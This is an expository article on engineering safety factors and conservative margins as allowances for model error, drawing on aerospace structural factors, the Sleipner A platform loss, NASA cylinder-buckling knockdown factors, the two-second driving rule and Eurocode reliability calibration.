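# Safety factors and conservative margins as compensation for model uncertainty

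## Safety factors, margins and model error

A safety factor is a number that an engineer multiplies a calculated load by, or divides a calculated strength by, before comparing the two. A margin is the gap kept between a calculated value and the limit it must not cross, stated as a difference or a ratio. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but expressing it as a number is fairly recent. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates the first recorded use of the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858, and in the 1860s a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Toxicologists also use safety factors. To set an acceptable daily intake of a food additive, they commonly divide the dose that did animals no harm by 100, as Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* explains.

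A safety factor protects against error in the calculation itself, among other things, and nobody can determine the size of that error from the calculation. This makes it hard to justify a particular size for the factor, even where everyone agrees that there should be one.

### One calculation

Suppose a bracket must carry a load of 100 units and the designer applies a factor of 1.5. The bracket then has to be strong enough for 150. (Aerospace engineers call the 100 the limit load and the 150 the ultimate load.) A strength calculation predicts that it will fail at 165. By the definition in Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a review for NASA, the margin of safety is

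165 / (100 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.10

so 10% remains after the factor has done its work. Many textbooks outside aerospace do the sum differently, as Raju and colleagues point out. They skip the design load of 150, call 165/100 = 1.65 the safety factor, and report a margin of 0.65. It's the same bracket, with a margin of 10% or 65% depending on what someone has already subtracted.

The bracket can carry a load of 100 even if its true strength is 39% below the predicted 165. If the load turns out to be 120, the strength can be only 27% below the prediction. The same margin has to cover both unexpectedly heavy loads and errors in the strength calculation, so using more of it for one leaves less for the other.

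Some margins are additive, meaning that they are a fixed amount, whereas the margin provided by a safety factor grows with the quantity it multiplies. Hansson gives the example of the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

### What the reserve has to cover

According to Hansson, structural engineers expect a safety factor to compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The first two are natural variation. The third is model error, the difference between what a model predicts and what actually happens. Most human error in design can also be counted as model error, because a slip in the calculation has the same effect as a bad theory. Unknown failure mechanisms are a separate category.

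Natural variation is the easiest kind of uncertainty to quantify. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between them is 30, which is 2.79 times the gap's standard deviation. Building codes call this ratio the reliability index. The probability of failure is about 0.0027, or roughly one structure in 370. Across many such structures, the share that fails will be close to this figure, because a weak batch of steel in one doesn't make the steel in another more likely to be weak.

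If the strength formula overestimates the average strength of this kind of structure by 10 units, so that the true average is 40, the same calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.032, or one in 32. An owner of 370 such structures should expect one failure if the formula is right and about twelve if it is wrong by this much. A formula's errors may partly cancel across many different designs, but not across copies of one design, because every copy has the same error.

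Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model. The same uncertainty may therefore change category when someone thinks of a new test. Li and colleagues still want the two kept separate in the calculation, because combining them can bias the result. The two are easily confused, as in the toxicologists' safety factor of 100, which is usually explained as 10 for the difference between animals and people, times 10 for differences among people. Hansson's entry attributes both factors to variability, but the first looks more like an allowance for model error, because the rat is used as a model for humans, and if it is a poor model for some substance, it is poor for every consumer of that substance.

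An engineer can't correct for model error through more calculation alone. Hansson remarks that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. Information about the error has to come from outside the model, ideally from experiments. *Model Uncertainties*, guidance from the JCSS, a committee on structural safety, notes that in many cases a good set of experiments is lacking and the figures for model uncertainty rest purely on engineering judgement.

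The loss of the Sleipner A platform shows how model error can cancel out a safety factor. In August 1991 its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord after a cell wall gave way during a lowering operation. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), who studied the failure for the firm that had designed the structure, report in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that the wall should have safely resisted the pressure of 70 metres of water. A safety factor of 1.5 would have required it to withstand 105 metres. The code's rules for strength in shear (the force that makes one part of a wall slide past the next) predicted failure at 120 metres, above that requirement, but the wall failed at about 65 metres.

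The designers also miscalculated the forces in the walls. They used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and solves for all of them together, and it underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, according to an excerpted report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The true stress was therefore nearly 1.9 times the computed one, which a factor of 1.5 could not have absorbed even with perfect strength rules. The designers could not simply have made everything thicker, because a platform with walls that are too thick won't float. Such structures get rather low factors for the same reason. A better model did exist. The first run of Collins and Vecchio's own analysis gave 62 metres, though they ran it after the wall had failed.

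The sources disagree about whether a safety factor covers the third kind, the failure modes nobody thought of. Hansson includes unknown mechanisms among the things a safety factor is for. Raju and colleagues write that the factor is not designed to account for poor understanding of failure modes, or for uncertainty in the external loads, which Hansson lists first. Their narrower reading seems safer to build an argument on. Extra thickness helps against an unforeseen mechanism only if that mechanism has to break through it, and nobody can know in advance whether it will. A calculated failure probability has the same gap. The handbook chapter *System Reliability* warns that a real structure has too many possible failure modes to include them all, so the probability applies to the idealised model and not directly to the structure. For such cases Hansson recommends a second, independent barrier.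 He would put lifeboats on a ship even if a convincing analysis showed that it could hardly sink, because the analysis might be wrong.

### A two-second stand-in

A surrogate is a simpler model used in place of another model. The reference is whatever the surrogate is compared with: a test, a trusted simulation or, if the surrogate imitates a neural network, the original network. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this the "referent" and allows it to be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed model.

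Drivers can count to two as a surrogate for working out a stopping distance, which is much harder. Rule 126 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the British guide for road users, sets a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front on high-speed roads. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026) reprints the Code's typical stopping distances, which can serve as the reference for this surrogate.

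| Speed (mph) | Distance covered in two seconds (m) | Typical stopping distance (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| 30 | 27 | 23 | +4 |
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 53 | −8 |
| 60 | 54 | 73 | −19 |
| 70 | 63 | 96 | −33 |

The table covers stopping for a stationary object. The rule does better in moving traffic, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop.

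An error is conservative if it leaves the system safer, so it is conservative to overestimate a stopping distance but to underestimate the strength of a bracket. The two-second rule is conservative at 20 and 30 mph, where it gives a longer gap than the car needs to stop, but the gap is too short from 50 mph upwards. *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, from the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, gives the formula behind the Code's distances as v + v²/20 feet at v miles per hour. In two seconds a car travels about 2.93v feet. This gap grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the total stopping distance overtakes the gap just below 39 mph.

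The validated domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with the reference. (NASA's stricter definition includes only the conditions in which the two agree well.) The table's validated domain is six speeds on an ordinary road. For rain and ice, which lie outside it, the Code uses what are in effect safety factors: at least double the gap on a wet road and up to ten times the gap on an icy one.

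References can be wrong too. The Code's distances assume that a driver reacts in 0.67 seconds. Brake's *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* reports an average of 1.5 seconds, based on evidence the road-safety charity requested from the Transport Research Laboratory. The slower reaction adds 11 metres at 30 mph, so the true stopping distance would be 34 metres, and a gap that had looked 4 metres too long would be 7 metres too short. Comparing the surrogate with the Code's table could not have revealed this error.

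### Average-case fidelity and worst-case bounds

The differences in the first four rows of the table average half a metre on the safe side, but a driver doing 50 mph is still 8 metres short.

Average-case fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches its reference on average over a set of inputs. It is the easiest measure of fidelity to obtain and the one people most often have. But a surrogate that is right on 999 of 1,000 inputs may be wrong on the one that matters, and its 99.9% score doesn't identify which input it gets wrong. Similarly, an average error of one metre over 1,000 cases could include an error of a kilometre in a single case. More testing reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If 1,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no mismatches, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and this bound holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the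 tested ones.

Designers remove material where a calculation shows strength to spare, so errors that overstate a part's strength tend to survive into the finished design. Collins and colleagues recount that the software used at Sleipner could check several thousand locations under several hundred load cases each. It picked out the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand, but these did not include the ends of the walls that failed.

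A worst-case bound is a proven limit on the difference between surrogate and reference over every input in a stated set. If the surrogate never differs from the reference by more than ε on that set, a margin of ε is enough to keep the quantity from exceeding a limit L. Whenever the surrogate's value is at most L − ε, the reference's value is at most L. An average error, however small, gives no such guarantee for any single input.

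The two-second rule is simple enough for its error to be bounded. From the two formulas, the gap falls short of the Code's stopping distance by less than a metre at any speed up to 40 mph, including speeds that nobody tabulated, so one extra metre covers the whole range. Extending the range to 70 mph increases the extra distance needed to 34 metres. A bound holds only for the range it was calculated for, and it can become so large that the surrogate is no longer much use. This bound also covers only the difference from the Code's figures, so Brake's slower drivers would still hit the car in front.

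### Five questions

The cases come from fields that use different words for similar things, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

1. What does the calculation or surrogate compute?
2. What reference do people check it against?
3. To which quantity do they apply the margin?
4. How do they set its size?
5. What does it leave uncovered?

Neural networks raise these questions in two ways. Some are themselves surrogates, such as a small network that replaces a slow physical calculation. Others are so hard to inspect that people judge them through a surrogate, such as the interpretable networks that researchers train to replace part of a language model. In both cases, a safety argument about the surrogate applies to the original only if someone can bound the difference between the two or leave a large enough margin to cover it.

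## Factors on load and on predicted strength in aerospace structures

Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires airliner designers in the United States to multiply the prescribed limit loads on the structure by a safety factor of 1.5. The wording dates from 1970 and was still in the Code in February 2026.

The matching rule for helicopters in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, defines limit loads as "the maximum loads to be expected in service". As with the bracket in the previous section, the ultimate load is the limit load times the factor. NASA's margin of safety is the allowable load (the highest the structure can carry without failing) divided by the ultimate load, minus 1. A structure with a margin of zero still passes. Engineers repeat the check for yielding (permanent deformation), usually with a smaller factor, because a wing has to spring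 back after its limit load but may stay bent after its ultimate load as long as it doesn't break.

A wing that passes with its load multiplied by 1.5 would also pass with its strength divided by 1.5 instead. The arithmetic is the same whether the factor is meant to cover errors in the load or in the strength, and NASA engineers have given opposite answers about which it covers.

### Where 1.5 came from

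In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to carry about five times his own weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice, quotes the letter and follows the idea through to the 1930s.

In the 1920s the US Army required the structure of each type of aircraft to survive a single design load, expressed as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Pilots had no separate limit to stay under. Engineers commonly assumed that the design load was about twice what a pilot would ever impose, but Muller and Schmid describe this factor of 2 as more of an opinion, based on limited data. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g (7.8 times the aircraft's weight) in a sharp pull-up in a fighter designed for 8.5 g. The Army later raised the requirement for fighters to 12 g.

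By 1930 test pilots had taken a PW-9 fighter, designed for 12 g, up to 9 g, which left a factor of only 1.33. Instruments on the same aircraft recorded tail loads of about two-thirds of the design value, and two teams drew opposite conclusions. One team assumed that the factor ought to be 2, so the tail load should have been only half the design value, and recommended higher design loads. The other assumed a factor of 1.5, which implies a load of two-thirds of the design value, and took the measurement as support for 1.5. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, acknowledge that nobody could substantiate 1.5 statistically at the time.

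Opinion moved towards a factor of 1.5 because aircraft kept flying to two-thirds of their design load, and sometimes beyond, without damage. The Air Corps, the Army's air arm, adopted the factor for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole aircraft in its design handbook of March 1934. The lower factor also let pilots manoeuvre harder. If a structure breaks at 12 g, a factor of 2 limits them to 6 g, whereas 1.5 allows 8 g. Shanley, an engineer who worked on the civil rules, favoured 1.5 mainly for this reason.

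While drawing up the new rules, the Air Corps also decided not to design for the worst flight on record. That would have raised the ultimate load to 15.75 g, and its engineers thought this would add too much weight and reduce performance too much. The limit load was therefore an operating boundary that pilots had already exceeded, not the largest load that an aircraft could meet.

Another account, from Raju and colleagues, ties the safety factor of 1.5 to aluminium. They write that by 1932 there was evidence that the parts of successful aircraft had not yielded in service. The common alloy of the time, 17ST, supposedly broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded. A part that had never yielded had therefore never carried more than two-thirds of its breaking load, and engineers settled on 1.5.

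The reasoning is plausible, but the numbers don't fit. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen reprint a 1940 table in which 17ST sheet breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and yields at 32,000, a ratio of 1.72. A common steel had a ratio of 1.27. The alloy with a ratio near 1.5, 24ST, was only coming into use when the Air Corps already had its factor for tails. Muller and Schmid, who rely largely on the recollections of an engineer who wrote Air Corps specifications, conclude that the ratio supported the decision but did not cause it.

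In 1939 a branch chief at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering base, considered lowering the safety factor of 1.5 because newer alloys yielded closer to their breaking point. The reply was that the factor allowed for many uncertainties in aircraft design, such as fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of parts, and that it might even help an aircraft that had come under shell fire. The factor stayed at 1.5, although nobody had calculated it from these uncertainties.

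### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The factor of 1.4 against breaking comes from an Air Force study for the booster of the X-20, a spaceplane that never flew. The engineers were unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, so they combined the 1.4 with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. According to Zipay and colleagues, they meant the 1.4 only for that booster and only together with the 1.1. NASA programmes nevertheless adopted 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0.

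NASA chose a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 to save weight, although the saving is small. Using data on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that structural weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604, so the lower factor makes the structure about 4% lighter. NASA compensated for the lower factor mostly by controlling the loads. It updated the ascent software on launch day, restricted flight during re-entry, and checked its structural models against instrument measurements from flight.

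Zipay and colleagues also roughly estimate the added risk. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that the limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that the structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. The chance that any one load breaks it is then about 1 in 290,000 with a factor of 1.5 and about 1 in 75,000 with a factor of 1.4. They warn that many other things affect reliability, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute figures.

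In the 1990s a working group of engineers from all the NASA centres agreed on a common minimum safety factor of 1.4 for metal structures. They used the same factor for crewed and robotic spacecraft because a lower one would not have saved enough weight to justify the risk. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014) keeps this minimum and requires case-by-case approval to use probabilistic criteria instead.

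### Loads or analysis

Zipay and colleagues believe that the factor covers loads above the limit, the deflections those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. They say firmly that it doesn't cover errors in analysis or modelling. One of their reasons is that the factor is older than digital computers and finite element programs, so nobody can have reserved part of it for mistakes made with them. This argument seems weak, because the engineers of 1930 had cruder methods and knew that they were crude. The PW-9 team that assumed a factor of 1.5 thought the extra 50 percent allowed for imperfect materials, approximations in analysis and lack of knowledge about loads.

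Their better reason is that overloads do happen, and the structure then needs its reserve. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, and the crew recovered and flew on. If errors in the predicted strength had already used up part of the reserve, less would remain for such a dive.

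Raju and colleagues, writing for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, an internal review body to which Larsen also belonged, reach the opposite conclusion. They say the factor covers uncertainty in the structural analysis but not in the external loads, and that its size depends on how accurately engineers understand and model the structure. The sources of uncertainty they list are the limits of finite element methods, the use of two-dimensional models for three-dimensional parts, and poor knowledge of how a part is held at its edges.

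They don't argue for this exclusion at length, but it follows from their definition of the limit load, which for an airframe is the highest load that the part experiences in the life of the whole fleet. No flight can exceed a limit load defined this way, so the factor can serve other purposes. Zipay and colleagues instead treat the limit load as a design criterion that some flights will exceed. Much of the disagreement is about this definition, and the history favours Zipay and colleagues, since the Air Corps knowingly set the limit below loads that pilots had already reached.

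NASA's own practice doesn't fit either account neatly. In several places the factor rises where analysis is harder, as Raju and colleagues would expect:

- In composite structures, NASA requires 1.4 for uniform material tested on a separate copy. Around joints and fittings, where the stresses may be difficult to analyse, it requires 2.0 if safety depends on the part.
- Unpressurised glass in robotic spacecraft needs a factor of 3.0 with a test, or 5.0 by analysis alone.
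- On the Swift space telescope, engineers used 1.4 for parts that went through strength tests and 2.0 for parts that they qualified only by analysis.

But Raju and colleagues also describe a factor that depends on the loads. For the Space Shuttle's External Tank, the large fuel tank to which the Orbiter was attached, engineers used 1.25 for highly predictable loads, such as weight and steady thrust, and 1.4 for the rest, then took a weighted average. If 80% of the load on a part was predictable, its factor was 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. If less than 75% was predictable, the full 1.4 applied. The lower factor for predictable loads suggests that the safety factor compensates at least partly for uncertainty in the loads.

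Zipay and colleagues make a similar exception, counting on the factor to cover a known simplification in the Shuttle analysis. To keep the work of checking tens of thousands of parts manageable, analysts could assume that a part was up to 10% thicker than the thinnest one the drawing allowed. If they assumed the full 10% for a part in simple tension, the thinnest acceptable copy would have a real factor of 1.4 / 1.1 = 1.27.

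Testing can partly reconcile the two positions. For launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft, NASA's standard practice is to build a separate copy of the structure and load it to the ultimate load. If the copy survives, any error in its predicted strength was too small to matter under the test loads, so most of the factor remains available for overloads in flight. Without a test, the same factor has to cover both overloads and errors in predicted strength. Some engineers came to treat 2.0 as a standard "no-test" factor. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor can't make up for a misunderstanding of how the load travels through the structure. Under NASA's standard, untested structures generally need larger factors too, but a larger factor alone doesn't justify skipping the test. The project also needs a reason to trust the analysis, such as the structure being simple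 or closely resembling one that has passed a test.

Strength tests don't reveal errors in the predicted load, which also comes from a model. On the first Shuttle flight, the pressure pulse from booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected. It matched a frequency at which the Orbiter naturally bends, and inspectors later found a buckled strut. Zipay and colleagues count this as a load above the limit, but it was equally a failure to predict the load. Predicted load and predicted strength can each be affected by both natural variation and model error, so the dispute about "loads" and "analysis" is not the same as the distinction between variation and error.

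Counting on the factor twice can be dangerous. A structure with a factor of 1.5 and a margin of zero survives a load 30% over the limit if the predicted strength is right. If its true strength is 20% below the prediction, it can still carry 1.2 times its limit load. If both happen, it breaks, because the load is 1.3 times the limit. A loads engineer who follows Zipay and colleagues and a stress analyst who follows Raju and colleagues could each approve this design and be correct under their own assumptions. In the rough probability estimate above, a structure 20% weaker than predicted has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of breaking under any one load, nearly 50 times the intended figure. Building codes reduce the problem by putting one factor on the load and another on the strength.

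### Why thin cylinders buckle early

Rocket designers account for one analysis error separately from the general safety factor. A rocket's body is mostly thin-walled cylinders under compression, which tend to fail by buckling, when the wall suddenly folds and loses much of its ability to carry load. Classical buckling theory overestimates the strength of such cylinders, often by a lot. Designers therefore multiply the predicted buckling load by a knockdown factor, a number below 1. NASA's safety factors don't include this correction, so a project has to apply it separately.

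For a metal cylinder of moderate length, the classical theory predicts buckling at a stress of about

0.605 × E × t / r

where E is the stiffness of the material, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. The theory assumes a perfect cylinder with an evenly spread load. When aircraft designers took up thin shells in the late 1920s, researchers began to test them and found much lower strengths. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), a design guide also known as SP-8007, some cylinders buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load. Even nominally identical cylinders, tested by the same researcher, gave widely scattered results.

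Small errors in shape are the main reason thin cylinders under axial compression buckle below the classical buckling load. A flat plate can carry more load after it buckles, but a thin cylinder usually can't. Von Kármán and Tsien showed that a buckled cylinder can be in equilibrium at loads below the classical one. At those loads the wall can be either smooth or folded, and a slight unevenness can be enough to change it from smooth to folded. Donnell and Wan included initial unevenness in the calculation in 1950 and found that the peak load fell sharply as the unevenness grew. An empty drinks can behaves similarly when someone stands on it and then taps its side.

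Other departures from the ideal usually matter less. Bending near the ends of a cylinder can reduce the buckling load by 10% to 20%. In one set of studies, uneven loading alone reduced it by 3% to 5%. The way the ends are held can matter much more. One theoretical end condition halves the buckling load, though real structures don't reproduce it.

Nearly all of these errors make the real cylinder weaker than predicted, so the classical theory has a large bias in the unsafe direction. The cylinder's strength depends on small bumps that early designers had not measured, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped them.

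### A curve under the test results

What they did have was a large number of tests. For each tested cylinder, researchers could divide the load at which it buckled by the load that the theory had predicted. NASA's recommended knockdown factor follows a curve drawn along the lower edge of these ratios. For plain metal cylinders under axial compression, with r/t up to 1,500, the published formula is

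γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r/t) / 16

and γ is the knockdown factor. The last column of the table gives the safety factor that would be needed to correct the prediction by the same amount.

| Radius divided by wall thickness | Knockdown factor γ | Equivalent factor, 1/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 1,500 | 0.18 | 5.6 |

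The factor falls as the wall gets thinner because the effect of a bump depends on its height relative to the wall's thickness. A half-millimetre bump is a twentieth of the thickness of a 10 mm wall but half that of a 1 mm wall.

For an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 1 metre, a wall 2 mm thick (r/t = 500) and a stiffness of 70 gigapascals, the theory predicts buckling at a stress of 85 megapascals, or a total load of about 1,065 kilonewtons. The knockdown factor of 0.32 reduces this to an allowable load of 343 kilonewtons. The designer then divides by the ordinary factor of 1.4, which leaves a limit load of 245 kilonewtons, or 23% of the original prediction.

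If the designer had relied on the factor of 1.4 alone, the permitted limit load would have been 760 kilonewtons. A cylinder as weak as the curve allows for would buckle at less than half that load. Even a factor of 3 would have been slightly too small, and applying a large enough factor to every part of the rocket would have made the other parts needlessly heavy.

Doubling the wall thickness to 4 mm raises the predicted load fourfold and the knockdown factor from 0.32 to 0.43, so the allowable load becomes 5.4 times as large.

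### The 2020 revision

SP-8007 first appeared in 1965 and was revised in 1968 and 2020. Its curve is a lower bound on past test results, which is much weaker than the worst-case bound of the previous section because nobody has proved that a cylinder can't fall below it. The curve protects a new cylinder to the extent that the cylinder resembles those that researchers tested.

Modern cylinders are often better than the original specimens, many of which were made and tested by methods that are now out of date. NASA's guide acknowledges that the old factors can make present-day designs overly conservative, which adds weight. If better evidence allowed a knockdown factor of 0.65 instead of 0.32 for the cylinder above, the wall could be 1.4 mm thick for the same allowable load, using 30% less metal. Removing weight later is expensive, and Zipay and colleagues report that the Shuttle programme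 budgeted $50,000 for each pound removed.

The earlier editions had no relevant test data for some modern cylinders, such as composite ones and large metal ones with stiffeners machined into the wall, so designers had to extrapolate as they saw fit. The knockdown factor might be too conservative for these structures or not conservative enough. In 2016 NASA added a caution about composite cylinders to its standard on safety factors.

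The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's Shell Buckling Knockdown Factor project set out to replace the old curve with factors calculated for particular designs. Mark Hilburger led the project and also wrote the 2020 revision. In the new method, engineers measure a cylinder's shape, its thickness and the unevenness of its loading surfaces, then include these measurements in a nonlinear finite element analysis. With careful measurements, such analyses generally predict buckling loads and displacements to within 5% of test results.

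However, a designer needs the factor before the cylinder is built, so can't measure its bumps. Surveys of full-scale cylinders partly solve this problem, because each manufacturing method leaves a recognisable pattern. A cylinder assembled from eight curved panels, for example, tends to be slightly oval overall, with eight waves around its circumference and further waves in multiples of eight. If the manufacturer keeps to the same process, measurements from earlier cylinders are a reasonable guide to the next one. The 5% figure applies to measured cylinders, so a design calculation needs a further allowance in case the pattern is worse than expected.

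The 2020 edition keeps the old empirical method and also includes the new one and a third that combines theory with some experimental input. All three are guidelines unless a programme requires them. The empirical curve is still convenient early in a design, when little is known about the cylinder beyond its dimensions. Designers of the Shuttle's boosters and External Tank used the original recommendations successfully. Adoption of the newer methods has been limited.

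### Revising the two factors

The cylinder in the example needs both the factor of 1.4 on load and the factor of 0.32 on predicted strength. Engineers disagree about what the 1.4 is for, whereas the 0.32 applies to a single kind of prediction and is based on that prediction's recorded errors. An engineer who thinks 0.32 is too low can check whether the tested cylinders resemble today's and add better tests. No comparable record supports 1.4 or 1.5. Engineers can point to decades of safe flying with these factors, but that experience doesn't show how much of the reserve covered heavy loads and how much covered bad predictions, or whether a smaller factor would have been as safe.

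The general factor has the advantage that it can help even when nobody has identified the error in advance. It gave the first Shuttle some protection against an ignition pulse that its engineers had failed to predict. A knockdown factor corrects only the error it was fitted to, and fitting it requires many cases where both the prediction and the true result are known. Researchers spent more than thirty years crushing thin cylinders before NASA published its first curve for them.

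## Factors calculated from a target probability of failure in building codes

NASA derived its knockdown factor for cylinders from the recorded errors of one kind of prediction. Since the 1970s, engineers who write building codes have tried to do something similar for ordinary buildings and bridges. They describe how much loads and strengths vary, choose an acceptable probability of failure, and calculate the factors that achieve it. In Europe the results appear in the Eurocodes, ten standards numbered EN 1990 to EN 1999. EN 1990 contains the safety rules that the others share.

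A designer who follows these codes still multiplies loads and divides strengths by safety factors, much as an aircraft designer does with the factor of 1.5. But someone else can, in principle, recalculate each factor and check whether it is large enough.

### Strength minus load

To find a probability of failure, an engineer treats the strength R and the load E as random variables, each with an average and a spread. The next step is to write down the limit state, which is the boundary between a structure that works and one that has failed. For a single part this is usually

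g = R − E

and the part fails if g is negative. According to Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, a survey of the method, failure usually means either collapse or breaking a limit on everyday performance.

If both variables are independent and follow a normal distribution, the reliability index is

β = (average R − average E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

where σ is the standard deviation. An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 2 in 100, an index of 3 to about 1 in 1,000, and an index of 3.8 to about 7 in 100,000.

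Suppose the strength of a part averages 1.5 and the load on it averages 1. The table shows how the index changes with the spread. Each percentage is a coefficient of variation (V), which is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Design | Variation in strength | Variation in load | Model error in strength | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | none | 4.0 | 3 in 100,000 |
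| B | 15% | 20% | none | 1.66 | 5 in 100 |
| A with model error | 5% | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 5 in 1,000 |

In design A, the standard deviations are 0.075 for strength and 0.1 for load, which combine to 0.125. The gap between average strength and average load is 0.5, or four times the combined standard deviation. Design B has the same safety factor of 1.5 but is more than a thousand times as likely to fail, because its material and its loads vary more.

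The last row repeats design A but allows for error in the strength formula. True strengths scatter around its predictions by 10%, on top of the 5% scatter in the material. The calculated probability of failure rises about 160-fold, although the factor is still 1.5. To bring the index back to 4.0, the average strength would have to be 1.97 times the average load in design A and 2.93 times in design B.

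The 5 in 1,000 probability of failure is an average over all the designs that engineers might check with the same formula. A design for which the formula is exactly right still has a 3 in 100,000 probability of failure. If a design's true average strength is 20% below the prediction, the probability is about 1 in 18. Most of the failures therefore come from a few designs whose strength the formula greatly overestimates.

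Real problems have more variables, and many don't follow a normal distribution. Engineers usually convert each one to a standard normal variable, then search for the point on the limit state closest to the point where every variable is at its mean. The distance between the two points is β. The search can settle on the wrong point, or the result can be inaccurate where the limit state is strongly curved, and Vrouwenvelder warns that both errors may go unnoticed.

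An older and simpler method has a worse problem. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* gives an example in which it produces three different indices for three equivalent ways of writing the same limit state. For design A, the method gives 4.0 if the engineer writes the limit state as strength minus load, but 3.63 if the engineer uses the logarithm of strength divided by load. (*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) is mainly about the revised European rules for concrete.)

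### From the index to partial factors

Designers usually use partial factors instead of calculating an index for each beam. They are called partial because each one covers only part of the uncertainty. In the Eurocodes, designers multiply each load by its own factor, divide each strength by another, and check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. American codes use a similar method called load and resistance factor design, in which designers multiply the strength by a number below 1 instead of dividing it.

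Design A shows how to get these factors from β. The engineer first works out how much each variable contributes to the combined spread. This share, written α, is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8 for the load and 0.075/0.125 = 0.6 for the strength. In the method that Vrouwenvelder describes, the engineer then moves each variable α × β standard deviations away from its average, in the unfavourable direction:

- load: 1 + 0.8 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.32
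- strength: 1.5 − 0.6 × 4 × 0.075 = 1.32

The most likely combination of high load and low strength at which the part fails is the one where both equal 1.32. The load factor is therefore 1.32 and the strength factor is 1.5/1.32 = 1.14. Their product is still the original 1.5, but the load, which varies more, now has the larger factor.

The factors in a code look different because designers normally start from characteristic values rather than averages. A material's characteristic strength is a low value that 95% of samples exceed. In design A it is 1.38, which already includes part of the allowance, so the factor on strength shrinks to 1.38/1.32, or about 1.04.

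EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for most structures, raising it to 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and lowering it to 3.3 where the consequences would be slight. In theory, the best target minimises the cost of building plus the expected cost of failure, with a separate limit to protect human life. The EN 1990 target, from which the factors are calculated, is a judgement. Vrouwenvelder points out that it does not account for how much extra safety costs, and that the standard does not indicate whether the target was based on economics or human safety.

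One set of factors also has to serve many structures. To calibrate it, code writers choose a range of typical designs, calculate β for each under trial factors, and adjust the factors until the β values are as close as possible to the target. They usually minimise the sum of squared differences, giving common designs more weight. Some use a formula that penalises a shortfall more than an excess, because a collapse does more harm than unnecessary concrete.

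Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated reliability indices for 810 combinations of material, failure type and load, using the current factors of 1.35 on permanent loads and 1.5 on all variable loads. With the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target. But individual indices ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, equivalent to failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 down to 3 in a million.

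The cause is the same as in designs A and B. Snow is harder to predict than the load on an office floor, yet designers multiply both by 1.5. When Köhler and colleagues calibrated a separate factor for each type of load, they got 2.35 for snow, 1.94 for wind, 1.60 for floor loads and 1.19 for permanent loads. Using separate factors reduced the standard deviation of the indices from 0.46 to 0.24.

Many of the factors in use came from earlier practice or expert judgement rather than from a target probability of failure. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, quotes a review by Roësset and Yao of how load and resistance factor design entered American codes. Code writers chose the factors so that the results would resemble earlier practice, not on the basis of the actual uncertainties. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*,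 report that most of the European factors for concrete come from expert judgement and comparison with older procedures. A factor that appears beside a target probability may therefore not have been calculated from it.

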